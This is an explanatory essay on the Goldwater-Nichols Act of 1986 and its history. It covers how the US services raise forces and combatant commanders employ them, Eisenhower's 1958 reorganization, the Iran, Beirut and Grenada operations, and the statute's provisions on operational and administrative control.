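# Force Providers and Force Employers under the Goldwater-Nichols Act

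## Who builds US military forces and who commands them

The present division of work in the US military comes from the Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986. The services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit people, train them and buy their equipment. Combatant commands, which are headquarters with forces from several services, use those people and that equipment in operations. The services are therefore force providers, and the combatant commanders are force employers. With a few exceptions, the officers who build forces do not command them in war. Congress passed the Act because a 1958 law with a similar aim had left the services with much of their old control over operations.

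The President and the Secretary of Defense, who are civilians, direct both those who build military forces and those who use them. It is therefore an open question whether dividing these roles spread power out or moved it from generals and admirals up to those two offices.

### The offices

The Constitution divides authority over the armed forces between Congress and the President. Congress declares war, raises armies, maintains a navy and writes the rules for both, but it may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. The President is commander in chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control and command traces civilian control of the military to these clauses. Civilian control means that elected and appointed civilians can decide military policy and get officers to carry it out. Civilians lack this control when the services ignore orders signed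 by the Secretary of Defense, or when the President only ratifies what the generals have settled among themselves.

The Secretary of Defense is a civilian whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. By statute, the Secretary has "authority, direction and control" over the whole Defense Department. The department has more than 2.8 million service members and civilians at over 4,600 sites, according to the July 2026 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the department's organization. Since September 2025, the executive branch has also called the department the Department of War. A largely civilian staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, helps the Secretary set policy, manage budgets, and oversee the services and the combatant commands.

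Three military departments, the Army, Navy and Air Force, build forces under the Secretary of Defense. They include five services, because the Marine Corps belongs to the Department of the Navy and the Space Force to the Department of the Air Force. A civilian service secretary leads each department and has legal responsibility for all its affairs. Each service has a chief, a four-star general or admiral who works under the service secretary's authority. For example, the Army's chief is the Chief of Staff of the Army, and the Navy's is the Chief of Naval Operations.

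The service chiefs also serve on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, along with a Chairman, a Vice Chairman and the head of the National Guard Bureau. The Joint Chiefs advise the President, the National Security Council and the Secretary of Defense, but they command no forces. The Chairman is by law the principal military adviser and must pass on the other chiefs' dissenting views. The Chairman does not command any forces either, though the Secretary may send orders to the combatant commanders through the Chairman.

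The combatant commands are the force employers. Each has a four-star commander whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The Congressional Research Service lists eleven commands, seven responsible for regions and four for functions.

| Command | Kind | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Africa Command | Regional | Africa except Egypt |
| Central Command | Regional | Egypt, West Asia, Central Asia |
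| European Command | Regional | Europe, parts of the Arctic and Atlantic Oceans |
| Northern Command | Regional | Defense of the US homeland; military relations with Canada and Mexico |
| Pacific Command | Regional | The Pacific, Australia, most of Asia |
| Southern Command | Regional | Central and South America, the Caribbean |
| Space Command | Regional | Everything from 100 km above sea level outward |
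| Cyber Command | Functional | Operations in computer networks |
| Special Operations Command | Functional | Special operations forces worldwide |
| Strategic Command | Functional | Deterrence of strategic attack; nuclear forces |
| Transportation Command | Functional | Moving forces by air, land and sea |

Congress mostly leaves this map to the executive branch, which changes it. U.S. Pacific Command (2026) announced in June that it was taking back its original name after some years as Indo-Pacific Command. In December 2025, The Independent reported a draft plan to cut the eleven commands to eight, with one new headquarters over Central, European and Africa Commands and another over Northern and Southern Commands. Congressional researchers still listed all eleven in July 2026. On September 30, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said in a speech that there would be a twelfth, according to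 *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). A Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 also includes a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and it would write five regional commands into statute, leaving the President and the Secretary less room to merge them.

### One brigade under two chains

An Army brigade, a unit of a few thousand soldiers, shows how the two sides fit together. At its home post, the brigade is under the administrative chain, which runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to the Secretary of the Army and the Army Chief of Staff. Army recruiters find its soldiers. The Army's Transformation and Training Command designs and trains its forces, and Army Materiel Command handles technology, purchasing and supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the Army. About two-thirds of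 the Regular Army is in units that are ready to deploy, and the rest recruits, schools, builds and mobilizes forces.

When the Secretary of Defense sends a brigade to a combatant commander who needs one, the brigade's orders for operations come down the operational chain, from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander. The Army Chief of Staff may have spent years shaping the brigade, but neither he nor the Secretary of the Army has operational command over it once it deploys.

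The mission at the Mexican border is a larger, current example. Northern Command has a joint task force there, which the 101st Airborne Division handed over to the 1st Armored Division in May 2026. More than 20,000 service members had deployed on the mission since March 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Joint Task Force Southern Border holds transfer of authority* (2026). The Army raised and trained both divisions, but authority over what they did at the border ran through Northern Command.

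The brigade's soldiers are still members of the Army. Every service member has a permanent place in a military department, and the Army continues to pay, promote and replace its people wherever they serve. A brigade in the field therefore has two sets of superiors for different matters. The combatant commander decides where it patrols, but the Army decided years earlier what vehicles it would use and what its sergeants would be taught, and the commander cannot quickly change either.

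The two chains meet in the service component, the part of a combatant command that one service supplies. For example, Naval Forces Central Command is the Navy's component of Central Command. The officer who leads a component takes operational orders from the combatant commander and relies on the parent service for people and supplies.

In December 2025 the Army brought the two roles even closer together by merging Forces Command, which had prepared most of its combat units at home, with its components for North and South America. The new Western Hemisphere Command is the Army component for both Northern and Southern Commands, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army activates Western Hemisphere Command in historic transition ceremony* (2025). The Congressional Research Service notes that it is also to include Army forces in the United States that stay under the Army Secretary's control. One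 four-star general therefore readies forces for the Army and leads forces for two combatant commanders, although the two roles remain legally separate.

### How two departments became one

Until 1947 the United States had no Secretary of Defense. A Department of War ran the Army, including its air forces, and a Department of the Navy ran the Navy and the Marine Corps. Each department had its own seat in the cabinet. *The Unified Combatant Command System* (Inamete, 2022) recounts that the lack of a single establishment caused serious trouble in coordinating the services during the Second World War. President Harry Truman told Congress in December 1945 that when the two departments disagreed in 1941, only the President could make a decision that bound both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, a makeshift wartime committee, relied on voluntary cooperation, which Truman expected to get harder as peacetime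 budgets tightened.

*The Department of Defense* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 1978) collects documents from the long argument over whether to create a single military department. War Department officials asked for one in April 1944. Navy officials replied that nobody had yet proved the case, and in 1945 they backed a rival plan by Ferdinand Eberstadt, a former war production official, who wanted separate departments for land, sea and air with councils to coordinate them. In January 1947 the two sides settled on a Secretary of Defense with "general direction" over three departments. The National Security Act, which Truman signed on July 26 of that year, put the War Department (now the Department of the Army), the Navy Department and a new Department of the Air Force under the Secretary, in what Congress at first called the National Military Establishment.

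The Navy resisted unification out of fear that it would produce a chief with too much power. The fear had some basis in the plans being considered. In March 1945 a committee of the Joint Chiefs had proposed a single Commander of the Armed Forces, and a War Department plan that October placed one Chief of Staff over the Army, Navy and air forces. People at the time called the danger the "man on horseback", meaning a soldier who turns military command into political rule. Navy leaders later used the phrase against the civilian Secretary of Defense as well, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Quiet Coup of 1949* (1999).

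Truman thought the danger lay in having two civilian secretaries, because each saw half of the military and became a partisan of that half, while real authority shifted to the Joint Chiefs, a purely military body. He believed that one civilian over the whole military would give the President and Congress somebody to hold responsible. Truman answered the charge that this put too much power in one person by saying the fear had no basis so long as that person was a civilian, subject to the President, Congress and the voters. John McCloy, then president of the World Bank and an adviser to Eberstadt, said more bluntly that he doubted the country need fear the man in uniform more than the civilians "to whom we have given far greater authority".

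McCloy meant his remark to reassure, but it also points to a gap in Truman's case. A system in which one civilian decides everything fully satisfies the definition of civilian control, but its safety depends on what checks that civilian.

### What makes an office powerful

Titles are a poor guide to power, since a four-star service chief commands no troops in the field. A better measure of any office is whether its holder can act alone, whether the holder can block others, and whether others can bypass or remove the holder.

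As Secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal had helped ensure that the new office of Secretary of Defense would coordinate the services without running them. When he became the first Secretary of Defense, he lacked the authority to settle the services' disputes over money and missions. The Joint Chiefs could decide only by unanimous vote, which gave each service what the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, called an "absolute veto power". The service secretaries could also bypass Forrestal and appeal to the President. By late 1948 Forrestal was asking Congress to strengthen the post.

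Congress did so in 1949 with amendments that created the Department of Defense under that name and gave the Secretary full direction over it. The service secretaries lost their seats on the National Security Council and their right to take recommendations straight to the President, though they could still make recommendations to Congress. The commandant of the Marine Corps, Clifton Cates, protested that the Secretary would have "entirely too much power". The Air & Space Forces Magazine account was written by an Air Force historian and shares the Air Force's usual sympathy for a strong Secretary, but the amendments themselves clearly strengthened the office.

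Congress left each service with less power after 1949 than before, but power in the department as a whole became more concentrated because what the services lost went to the one office above them all. Taking power from an office reduces concentration only if that power goes somewhere the strongest office does not already control.

If Congress moves wartime command of a brigade from the Army Chief of Staff to the head of European Command, the Chief of Staff is weaker, and two officers share the authority that one held before. Neither can use the brigade for private ends without the other noticing. But both answer to the Secretary of Defense, who may well be stronger because each subordinate now holds only part of that authority. If Congress kept part of the authority for itself by requiring its own vote before the brigade could leave the country, some of the power would leave the executive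 branch.

Defenders of concentrated authority find their best evidence in the years from 1947 to 1949. Vandenberg complained that the chiefs were under pressure to reach "some agreement, any agreement", and that the country deserved right decisions instead of the best deal that three services could strike. Objections to concentration persisted into the 1980s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *American Chieftains* (2002) quotes John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy during the debate over Goldwater-Nichols, warning that the reforms "would centralize too much power in Washington and diminish civilian control". Lehman had an office to protect, but his argument is serious. Truman wanted a single civilian whom Congress could hold responsible, whereas Lehman saw strong service secretaries as part of civilian control, which a reform that weakened them could also weaken.

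How much a service secretary can resist depends heavily on how easily the secretary can be removed. At the start of September 2026 the Army had neither a confirmed Secretary nor a confirmed Chief of Staff, according to Roll Call's *Hawks lament Pentagon ‘churn’ after Army secretary’s resignation* (2026). Secretary Dan Driscoll had resigned amid reports of tension with Hegseth, and the President had made Adam Telle acting secretary, according to CBS News' *Trump names engineering official Adam Telle as acting Army secretary* (2026). Those reports do not establish that anyone forced Driscoll out. The office kept working without a confirmed secretary, and on October 1 the acting secretary ordered the creation of a new Army command for autonomous systems. A service secretary has broad legal powers, but the President can choose who exercises them, at least for a time, without waiting for the Senate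 to confirm a successor.

The 1949 amendments left the service chiefs with legal authority to command their own forces. In 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress to end that authority.

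## Eisenhower's 1958 reorganization and why the services kept their hold until 1986

During the Second World War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose one of their members to direct each overseas command on behalf of the rest, as its executive agent. The practice outlasted the war, and by the 1950s each unified command (a multi-service combatant command) took its orders through the service that acted as its agent. A service could therefore both raise forces and direct their use. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Defense Organization* (1985), a staff study that made the case for reform, traces many of the services' later attitudes to this arrangement.

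In 1953 President Eisenhower replaced the service chiefs with the civilian service secretaries as the agents, so that orders would pass through accountable civilians. This lengthened the chain of command, which now ran from the President to the Secretary of Defense, a service secretary, that service's chief, and finally the commander. In an emergency the service secretary handed control of combat operations to the chief, so a service chief would still have sent the orders in a war. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Reorganization of the Defense Establishment* (1958), Eisenhower called this chain "cumbersome and unreliable in time of peace and not usable in time of war".

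### What Eisenhower asked for and what Congress gave him

Eisenhower could end the use of executive agents on his own authority, and he told Congress in his April 3 message that he had ordered an end to the practice. He could not repeal the statutes that gave the Air Force Chief of Staff command of major Air Force units and the Chief of Naval Operations command of the Navy's operating forces, so he asked Congress to repeal every provision that made anyone but the Secretary of Defense responsible for military operations. He also wanted unified commanders to have full authority over their service components. At the time, their authority was partial, and some of it took effect only in an emergency.

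Much of the message concerned the Secretary's power over the rest of the department. Eisenhower wanted the Secretary to be able to move or abolish functions, control research and shift money more freely. He objected to a clause requiring the military departments to be "separately administered", because the same law put them under the Secretary's direction. He also proposed making the Joint Chiefs the Secretary's staff for directing operations, with more officers to help them.

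Eisenhower had wanted the Secretary of Defense to have more control over money than he requested in April 1958. On January 7 he told Republican congressional leaders that all appropriations should go to the Secretary, who should also control appointments and promotions, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. His April message asked only that Congress appropriate funds in a way that gave the Secretary enough authority and flexibility.

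Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee and had long protected the Navy and the Marine Corps, led the opposition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eisenhower and the Eight Warlords* (2017) recounts his warnings about a Prussian-style general staff and a Secretary who could become a military strongman. Senator Stuart Symington replied that Nazi Germany had been a party dictatorship in which Hitler, a civilian, used the high command to impose his will on the army. Symington concluded that a country's political institutions protect its liberty, whatever the design of its military staff. But his example also counts against the plan he was defending, because nothing checked Hitler's civilian authority.

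Vinson's committee accepted most of the plan but required the Secretary of Defense to exercise his authority through the service secretaries, which Eisenhower called a "legalized bottleneck". Another clause let service secretaries and chiefs take recommendations to Congress on their own initiative after informing the Secretary, which Eisenhower called "legalized insubordination". Congress removed the requirement to act through the service secretaries from the final law but kept the clause letting the secretaries and chiefs approach Congress.

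Congress gave Eisenhower most of what he wanted on command, but less on money and organization, in the *Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1958* (Public Law 85-599), which he signed on August 6.

| Eisenhower's request | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Orders go straight from the President and the Secretary to the combatant commanders | Provided for "a clear and direct line of command" and limited the service chiefs to supervising their forces |
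| Commanders have full command of their forces | Gave them "full operational command" but left administration and support to the military departments |
| The Secretary can move or abolish functions | Agreed, but let either house block changes to major combat functions |
| The departments are no longer "separately administered" | Changed the phrase to "separately organized" |
| The Joint Staff can exceed 210 officers | Raised the limit to 400 and barred the staff from becoming a general staff |
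| Appropriations give the Secretary authority and flexibility | Continued to appropriate most funds to the military departments |

The rule on combat functions let Congress block changes. The Secretary had to report a proposed change to the armed services committees and wait 30 days. If either committee reported a resolution against moving a major combat function, its house had another 40 days to vote the change down. The President could override the rule in war or under an imminent threat of war. Congress also named naval aviation and the Marine Corps as parts of the Navy in the Act's opening statement of policy, and the Navy's opposition faded.

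The 1958 law took command of forces away from the services but left them the budgets on which every commander depended. In his *Statement by the President on the Defense Reorganization Bill* (1958), Eisenhower wrote that Congress had met all his recommendations except in relatively minor respects. Air & Space Forces Magazine likewise reports no important difference between the plan and the law. These assessments are fair about the chain of command but too generous about money.

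### Eisenhower's motives

Eisenhower's stated reason for the 1958 plan was unity of command. He had led American and British land, sea and air forces in North Africa, the Mediterranean and the invasion of France, and by 1945 he was saying that separate land, sea and air wars no longer existed. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the plan mainly to this experience.

New weapons, rather than wartime experience, explain why Eisenhower acted when he did. In August 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and two months later it used the same kind of rocket to put Sputnik into orbit. An attack might now come with almost no warning, leaving little time for orders to pass through extra offices. The new weapons were also expensive and did not clearly belong to any one service, so the services fought over them. Eisenhower told Congress that the Secretary of Defense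 was managing programs worth well over $40 billion a year, and he complained that the services duplicated work and spent defense money on publicity against each other.

Celeste Ward Gventer's *Defense reorganization for unity* (2019), a doctoral dissertation, disputes accounts that take Eisenhower's stated purpose at face value. Gventer argues that he had competed with the service chiefs over national strategy and military doctrine throughout his first term and half of his second. By her account, removing difficult officers had not ended the resistance, so he set out to reduce the chiefs' role permanently. She sees the conflict as deep-rooted because the services had developed their own doctrines and had often filled gaps in national strategy that civilians left open.

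The message to Congress partly supports her. Eisenhower ordered closer supervision of the services' press and congressional offices, though unity of command in the field does not require control over them. He also announced that he would promote officers above two-star rank only on the Secretary's recommendation, and only if they could rise above "extreme service partisanship". Other proposals fit her argument less well. Eisenhower wanted each chief to hand much of his service's business to a deputy and make his work on the Joint Chiefs, which included strategic planning, his main duty. He would hardly have asked for that if he simply wanted the chiefs out of strategy. He probably wanted their help with strategy on the Secretary's terms, without separate commands to give them more bargaining power. If so, moving power up to the Secretary was one aim of the reform.

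### How the services kept their influence

On December 31, 1958, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy issued the directive that put the Act into practice. He wrote that the chain of command ran from the President to the Secretary and "through the Joint Chiefs of Staff" to the combatant commanders. Congress had not put that phrase in the law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's staff thought the phrase could mean that the chiefs passed on the Secretary's orders, that they served as his military staff, or that they were a link in the chain with power to decide. The staff concluded that in practice the chiefs mostly acted as a link in the chain.

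Some senior officers still believed after 1958 that the Joint Chiefs held command. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the Chief of Naval Operations, stated in 1968 that they "exercise command of all operating forces". During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson, then Chief of Naval Operations, how the Navy would stop the first Soviet ship. By one reconstruction, Anderson ended the argument by suggesting that McNamara return to his office and let the Navy run the blockade. Eisenhower's plan had left room for this view, because the officers he made the Secretary's operational staff also led the services.

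Control over money and careers gave the services a stronger hold than McElroy's wording did. General David Jones, who later became Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had once led the Air Force component in Europe. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols* (2011), he described having two bosses, the head of European Command and the Air Force Chief of Staff. The Chief of Staff assigned his people, controlled their rewards, and supplied his money and equipment. Jones estimated that this gave the Chief of Staff nine times as much influence over him as the head of European Command had.

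The Joint Chiefs' rules for the combatant commands, which dated from 1948, made this worse. A unified commander normally had to direct his forces through the component commanders and could not lead a component himself. The component commanders could take service matters directly to their service chiefs. John Cushman, a retired Army lieutenant general, wrote that they negotiated with the unified commander more as equals than as subordinates. The unified commander also had reason for caution, because he usually came from the service that supplied most of his forces and depended on its chief for resources and his next post. In 1970 a panel reviewing the department found unification in these commands "more cosmetic than substantive".

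In 1985 four of the six unified commanders told Congress that the rules did not restrict them too much, while the heads of Pacific Command and Readiness Command reported problems. The commanders' answers went to the Senate through Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, who opposed reform, which may have made them less candid. Even so, most of the six said they had too little influence over resources for their responsibilities.

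The capture of the USS *Pueblo*, an intelligence ship, in January 1968 showed the danger of leaving nearby commanders without authority over enough forces to respond. When North Korean vessels seized the ship, the admiral in Japan who controlled it had no forces that could help. He asked the Fifth Air Force, which had nothing ready, and assumed that Washington would alert the Seventh Fleet, whose carrier *Enterprise* was about 500 miles away. Almost three hours passed before the carrier changed course. North Korea held the crew for 11 months. Service rivalry does not fully explain the failure to respond, since the ship, the admiral and the carrier all belonged to the Navy.

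### Iran, Beirut and Grenada

On April 24, 1980, US forces set out to rescue 53 American hostages in Tehran. Eight helicopters left the carrier *Nimitz* to meet transport planes at a landing strip in the Iranian desert. Three of them could not complete the mission, and the commander on the scene called it off. During the withdrawal, a helicopter hit a transport plane, and eight men died. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), by six senior officers under retired Admiral James Holloway, attributed the decision to abort to unexpected helicopter failures and poor visibility. A clearer chain of command would not have prevented either problem, and the group judged command at the top excellent.

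Command was weaker below the head of the task force. The Joint Chiefs had no standing organization for such a raid, so they had to create a staff, choose units and train them from scratch. According to the Senate staff, more than one officer seemed to be in charge of helicopter training for the first two months. A full rehearsal would probably have exposed the confusion, but the force never held one.

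Service interests may also have affected the choice of pilots. Marines flew some of the Navy helicopters, although Holloway's group thought Air Force pilots with long-range experience would probably have learned the mission faster. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, testified that every service had wanted a part in the raid. Holloway's group nevertheless concluded that none of the alternatives it had identified could have guaranteed success. According to a harsher memorandum that the State Department later published, the same evidence raised grave doubts about the Joint Chiefs' ability to plan such operations.

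The bombing in Beirut on October 23, 1983, had less to do with divided command. The attack destroyed a Marine headquarters at the airport and killed 241 US service members, who were in Lebanon as part of a multinational peacekeeping force. The Marines' orders came through European Command, its naval component, the Sixth Fleet, and an amphibious task force. According to the Long Commission's *Operational Chain of Command*, part of an inquiry ordered by the Secretary of Defense, none of those headquarters effectively supervised the Marines' security. Officers up the chain thought it improper to tell the commander ashore how to protect his force. After a bomb hit the US embassy that April, a European Command team checked the security of another US military office in Beirut, but its orders did not cover the Marines.

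The chain of command was long and poorly supervised, but there was only one. European Command added the Marines to the team's duties after the attack, which suggests that it already had the authority. The Long Commission's *Part Ten -- Conclusions and Recommendations* lists several other causes. Commanders understood the mission differently, the rules of engagement did not prepare the Marines for a vehicle bomb, and intelligence officers passed on many warnings but little that the Marines could use. Local commanders had housed about 350 people in one building and ordered sentries at four posts not to load their weapons. President Ronald Reagan (1983) agreed with the commission that tradition and training had left US forces poorly equipped for state-supported terrorism.

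Two days after the Beirut bombing, US forces invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada. They rescued American medical students and won quickly, but the services struggled to work together. Eighteen Americans were killed. Atlantic Command had first planned to send one Marine unit. After the Joint Chiefs reviewed the plan, the Marines took the north of the island and the Army took the south. Some critics suspected that every service had insisted on a part in the operation. The Senate staff found no direct proof of this, and the Joint Chiefs replied that there were too many targets for one Marine battalion.

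Divided command did cause some of the trouble. No single officer commanded the ground forces, so Army and Marine units had to settle disagreements themselves when they came close together. The admiral in charge had no Army officers on his staff until three joined in a hurry. Navy pilots flew on the first day without knowing the Army Rangers' plans.

Communications failed for a different reason. Each service had bought its own radios, and many Army units could not talk to the Navy ships offshore. One officer reportedly used a calling card at a pay phone to ask his base in the United States for help in coordinating fire. General Wallace Nutting, head of Readiness Command, told the Senate that the problem began with the law, which makes each military department responsible for equipping forces for its own environment. This was a failure by the force providers, and giving commanders more authority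 over operations would not have produced compatible radios. Some other difficulties, such as hurried planning and an airfield that could handle only one plane at a time, would have hampered forces from a single service too. The Senate staff had not seen all the after-action reports, so its account may be incomplete.

### The campaign for reform

Jones was Chairman of the Joint Chiefs when the Iran raid failed. On February 3, 1982, a few months before he retired, he appeared with Weinberger at a House hearing on the budget and said the department's organization was inadequate. He said that the Joint Chiefs' search for unanimity still gave each service a veto, and that no chief could easily argue that another service deserved more of the money. Eliason (2026), in *Executive Summary*, an editorial for the fortieth anniversary of Goldwater-Nichols, judges that the Act would probably have failed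 without Jones.

Few of Jones's colleagues supported him. Army Chief of Staff Edward Meyer thought Jones's proposals did not go far enough, but John Vessey, the next Chairman, told Congress that the chiefs saw no need for sweeping change. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, blocked reform bills that came from the House until he retired in January 1985.

Navy Secretary John Lehman revived Vinson's argument that a stronger Chairman would lead to a Prussian-style general staff. The Senate staff answered that the German General Staff had never commanded the navy or the air force, and that its power was more a product of German militarism than a cause of it. This addressed the Prussian comparison, but not Lehman's broader worry about concentrating power in Washington. Weinberger's opposition is harder to explain by self-interest, since reform was supposed to put the Defense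 Secretary's authority beyond doubt. He was busy with Reagan's military buildup and did not think organization was a problem. Some also feared that a stronger Chairman would weaken the Secretary.

Tower's successor, Barry Goldwater, and the committee's senior Democrat, Sam Nunn, both favored reform. They put James Locher of the committee staff in charge of a study, which appeared in October 1985 and contained 91 recommendations in 645 pages. The most drastic was to abolish the Joint Chiefs and replace them with a council of senior officers on their last tour of duty. Nunn had planned for the study to include extreme proposals so that the eventual bill would look moderate. The study was therefore a work of advocacy, although much of its evidence came from officers who had served in the system. A Pentagon spokesman replied that "the decision-making machinery is running smoothly", according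 to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985).

Support from outside Congress made the reformers harder to dismiss. Six former Secretaries of Defense endorsed reform in February 1985. Reagan then asked a commission under David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and former Deputy Secretary of Defense, to review how the department worked. The Packard Commission examined budgets and weapons buying as well as the combatant commands. In early 1986, it also called for a stronger Chairman and more powerful commanders.

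Goldwater and Nunn met the Joint Chiefs at the Pentagon on February 3, 1986. The new Chairman, Admiral William Crowe, backed the bill, but most of the service chiefs attacked it. The next morning, the committee received eight letters from military leaders, and only Crowe's was favorable. The committee approved the bill in March without a dissenting vote. In April Reagan cited the Packard Commission in a radio address and endorsed reform over Weinberger's objections. The Goldwater-Nichols Act, which he signed on October 1, 1986, made explicit in law the chain of command that Eisenhower had sought in 1958.

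## What the 1986 Act says about the two lines of authority

Most of the Goldwater-Nichols Act amends title 10 of the US Code, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. Congress covered the force employers in a new chapter 6, on combatant commands, and the force providers elsewhere in the title, with a section for each service secretary. A 2018 law renumbered those sections, so section numbers in older sources can be misleading. Section 8013, for example, once covered the Secretary of the Air Force and now covers the Secretary of the Navy.

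U.S. Congress' *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (1986) opens with eight aims. The first includes strengthening civilian authority in the department, and two others are to give the combatant commanders clear responsibility for their missions and enough authority to match it. None of the eight is to spread power among more offices. The National Defense University's *Why We Fight Jointly* (2026), a set of teaching slides, fairly describes the Act as an attempt to rebalance power between the regional commands and the services, but it leaves out the Secretary of Defense, who has authority over both.

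### The service secretaries as force providers

Each service secretary is responsible for "all affairs" of the military department and has the authority needed to conduct them. Congress listed twelve functions as part of this responsibility:

- recruiting
- organizing
- supplying
- equipping, which includes research and development
- training
- servicing
- mobilizing
- demobilizing
- administering, which includes morale and welfare
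- maintaining
- building, outfitting and repairing military equipment
- building and repairing facilities, and acquiring land for them

The list does not include directing military operations. The service secretary's powers are also subject to the authority of the Secretary of Defense and to chapter 6. If the secretary's control of supply or training conflicts with a power that chapter 6 gives a combatant commander, the commander's power prevails. The secretary must also meet the combatant commands' present and future needs "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves a service some room to argue that a request is impractical.

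Within each department, the Act strengthened the civilian secretary against the service chief, although John Lehman had warned that reform would diminish civilian control. Congress gave the secretary's office sole responsibility for acquisition, auditing, financial management, information management, inspections, relations with Congress and public affairs. The chief's military staff can advise on these matters but cannot have its own office for any of them. Every service secretary was still subordinate to the Secretary of Defense.

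The service chief works under the service secretary's authority and can supervise forces only in ways consistent with the combatant commanders' powers. Congress also reworded the duties of the Army Staff, the headquarters staff under the Army's chief. Those duties had included reporting on the Army's preparation "for military operations", which Congress changed to preparation "to support military operations by combatant commands".

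Service secretaries and chiefs kept the right to make recommendations to Congress after informing the Secretary of Defense. Eisenhower had called this "legalized insubordination". The right is one of the few powers in the Act that a service leader can use without the Secretary's consent.

### The combatant commanders as force employers

The President, acting through the Secretary of Defense, creates combatant commands and decides what kinds of forces they should have. Congress does not vote on new commands. Except during hostilities, the Act required only that the President notify Congress within 60 days of creating one.

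Section 162 governs which forces a commander gets. In 1986 Congress told the service secretaries to assign "all forces" to combatant commands, except those needed for the services' own functions. The Secretary of Defense directed which command received each force. In 2016 Congress changed "all forces" to "specified forces". Under the current text of the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands*, unassigned forces stay with their military departments.

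The 2016 change strengthened the services' legal control over forces at home, but the Secretary of Defense still decides how many forces remain there. Only the Secretary can authorize transfers between commands, under procedures the President has approved.

Section 162 also sets out the operational chain, which runs from the President to the Secretary to the combatant commander "unless otherwise directed by the President". A President could therefore give orders directly to a commander or put another official between the commander and the Secretary. On its face, the section would even let a President return a service chief to the chain, which included the chiefs before 1958.

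Congress barred the Chairman and Vice Chairman from commanding any of the armed forces. Under section 163, the President may direct that orders pass through the Chairman, and the Secretary may ask the Chairman to oversee the commands' activities, but neither arrangement gives the Chairman command authority. The Act therefore ended the uncertainty that Secretary McElroy's 1958 directive had left about the Joint Chiefs' place in the chain of command.

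Section 164 lists the commander's powers over assigned forces. The commander can:

- direct all aspects of military operations, joint training and logistics
- set the chain of command within the command
- organize forces
- employ forces
- delegate command functions to subordinates
- coordinate and approve administration, support and discipline as far as the mission requires
- help choose subordinate commanders and staff, suspend officers, and convene courts-martial

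Several of these powers address complaints made before 1986. The Act let the commander design the chain of command, a choice the Joint Chiefs' old rules had restricted. The power over support gave the commander some say in matters that the 1958 law left to the military departments. Congress also added the combatant commanders and the Secretary of Defense to the officials who can convene a general court-martial, the military's highest trial court.

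All these powers apply "unless otherwise directed by the President or the Secretary of Defense", so Congress strengthened the commanders relative to the services but left the Secretary able to limit their new powers. After consulting the Chairman, the Secretary must give commanders enough authority to command effectively. A commander who thinks that authority is insufficient must promptly tell the Secretary.

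### Three types of authority over one destroyer

US military doctrine names the different kinds of authority over a unit. One of them, combatant command authority, is the full set of powers in section 164. Only a combatant commander holds it, and the commander cannot delegate it.

Operational control is the part of that authority that covers using forces, which means organizing them, giving them tasks and directing them toward an objective. A combatant commander can delegate it to a subordinate, and the Secretary of Defense can give it to another combatant commander for a limited time. It does not normally include control over logistics, discipline, or a unit's training and internal organization.

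Administrative control covers staffing, training and supplying a unit and repairing its equipment. It runs down the administrative chain from the service secretary but is subject to the combatant commander's authority.

Suppose the Navy bases a new destroyer in Hawaii and assigns it to Pacific Command. The Secretary of Defense later lends it to Central Command for six months.

| Stage | Order | Who can give it |
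|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Report for basic training | Navy officers under the Secretary of the Navy |
| Joining the fleet | Assign the ship to Pacific Command | The Secretary of the Navy, as the Secretary of Defense directs |
| Preparing in Hawaii | Repair the engines or practice firefighting | Navy officers with administrative control |
| Preparing in Hawaii | Train with Army and Air Force units | The head of Pacific Command |
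| Leaving for the Middle East | Serve under Central Command | The Secretary of Defense |
| On patrol | Escort a tanker | The head of Central Command, usually through the naval component |
| On patrol | Promote a sailor or replace a radar | The Navy |
| Going home | Return to Pacific Command | The Secretary of Defense |
| Back in Hawaii | Enter a shipyard or move sailors to new posts | The Navy |

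During the patrol, the head of Central Command has operational control of the destroyer and the Navy has administrative control. The head of Pacific Command keeps combatant command authority over the ship but does not direct the patrol. The three have different powers, so the destroyer's captain should rarely receive conflicting orders.

Their decisions can still conflict. If an engine starts to fail, Navy engineers may want the destroyer in port while Central Command wants it to escort tankers for another week. Operational control lets the head of Central Command keep it on patrol, but he cannot make the Navy buy a better engine. If the two sides cannot agree on when the ship should go home, the Secretary of Defense decides.

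The destroyer example also shows that the division is only a limited check on power. The Navy has no legal right to withhold the ship if it dislikes the mission, because the Secretary of Defense can order the Navy to provide the ship and Central Command to use it.

### Where the two lines meet

Component commanders still have superiors in both chains. General Jones had described the service chiefs as having much more influence over them than the other chain had, and the Act tried to reduce that influence.

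A service can no longer choose a component commander without the combatant commander's agreement, unless the Secretary of Defense waives the requirement. The combatant commander evaluates the component commander's performance and sends the evaluation to the service secretary and the Chairman. The combatant commander can also suspend any officer assigned to the command and recommend a new assignment. However, the component commander still belongs to the service and needs its support for a later career.

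Congress also dealt with component commanders who went around the combatant commander to their service chiefs. On any matter within the combatant commander's authority, they must follow that commander's procedures for communicating with the rest of the department. On other matters, they can still talk to their service chiefs, but the combatant commander can require them to report all their communications with the rest of the department.

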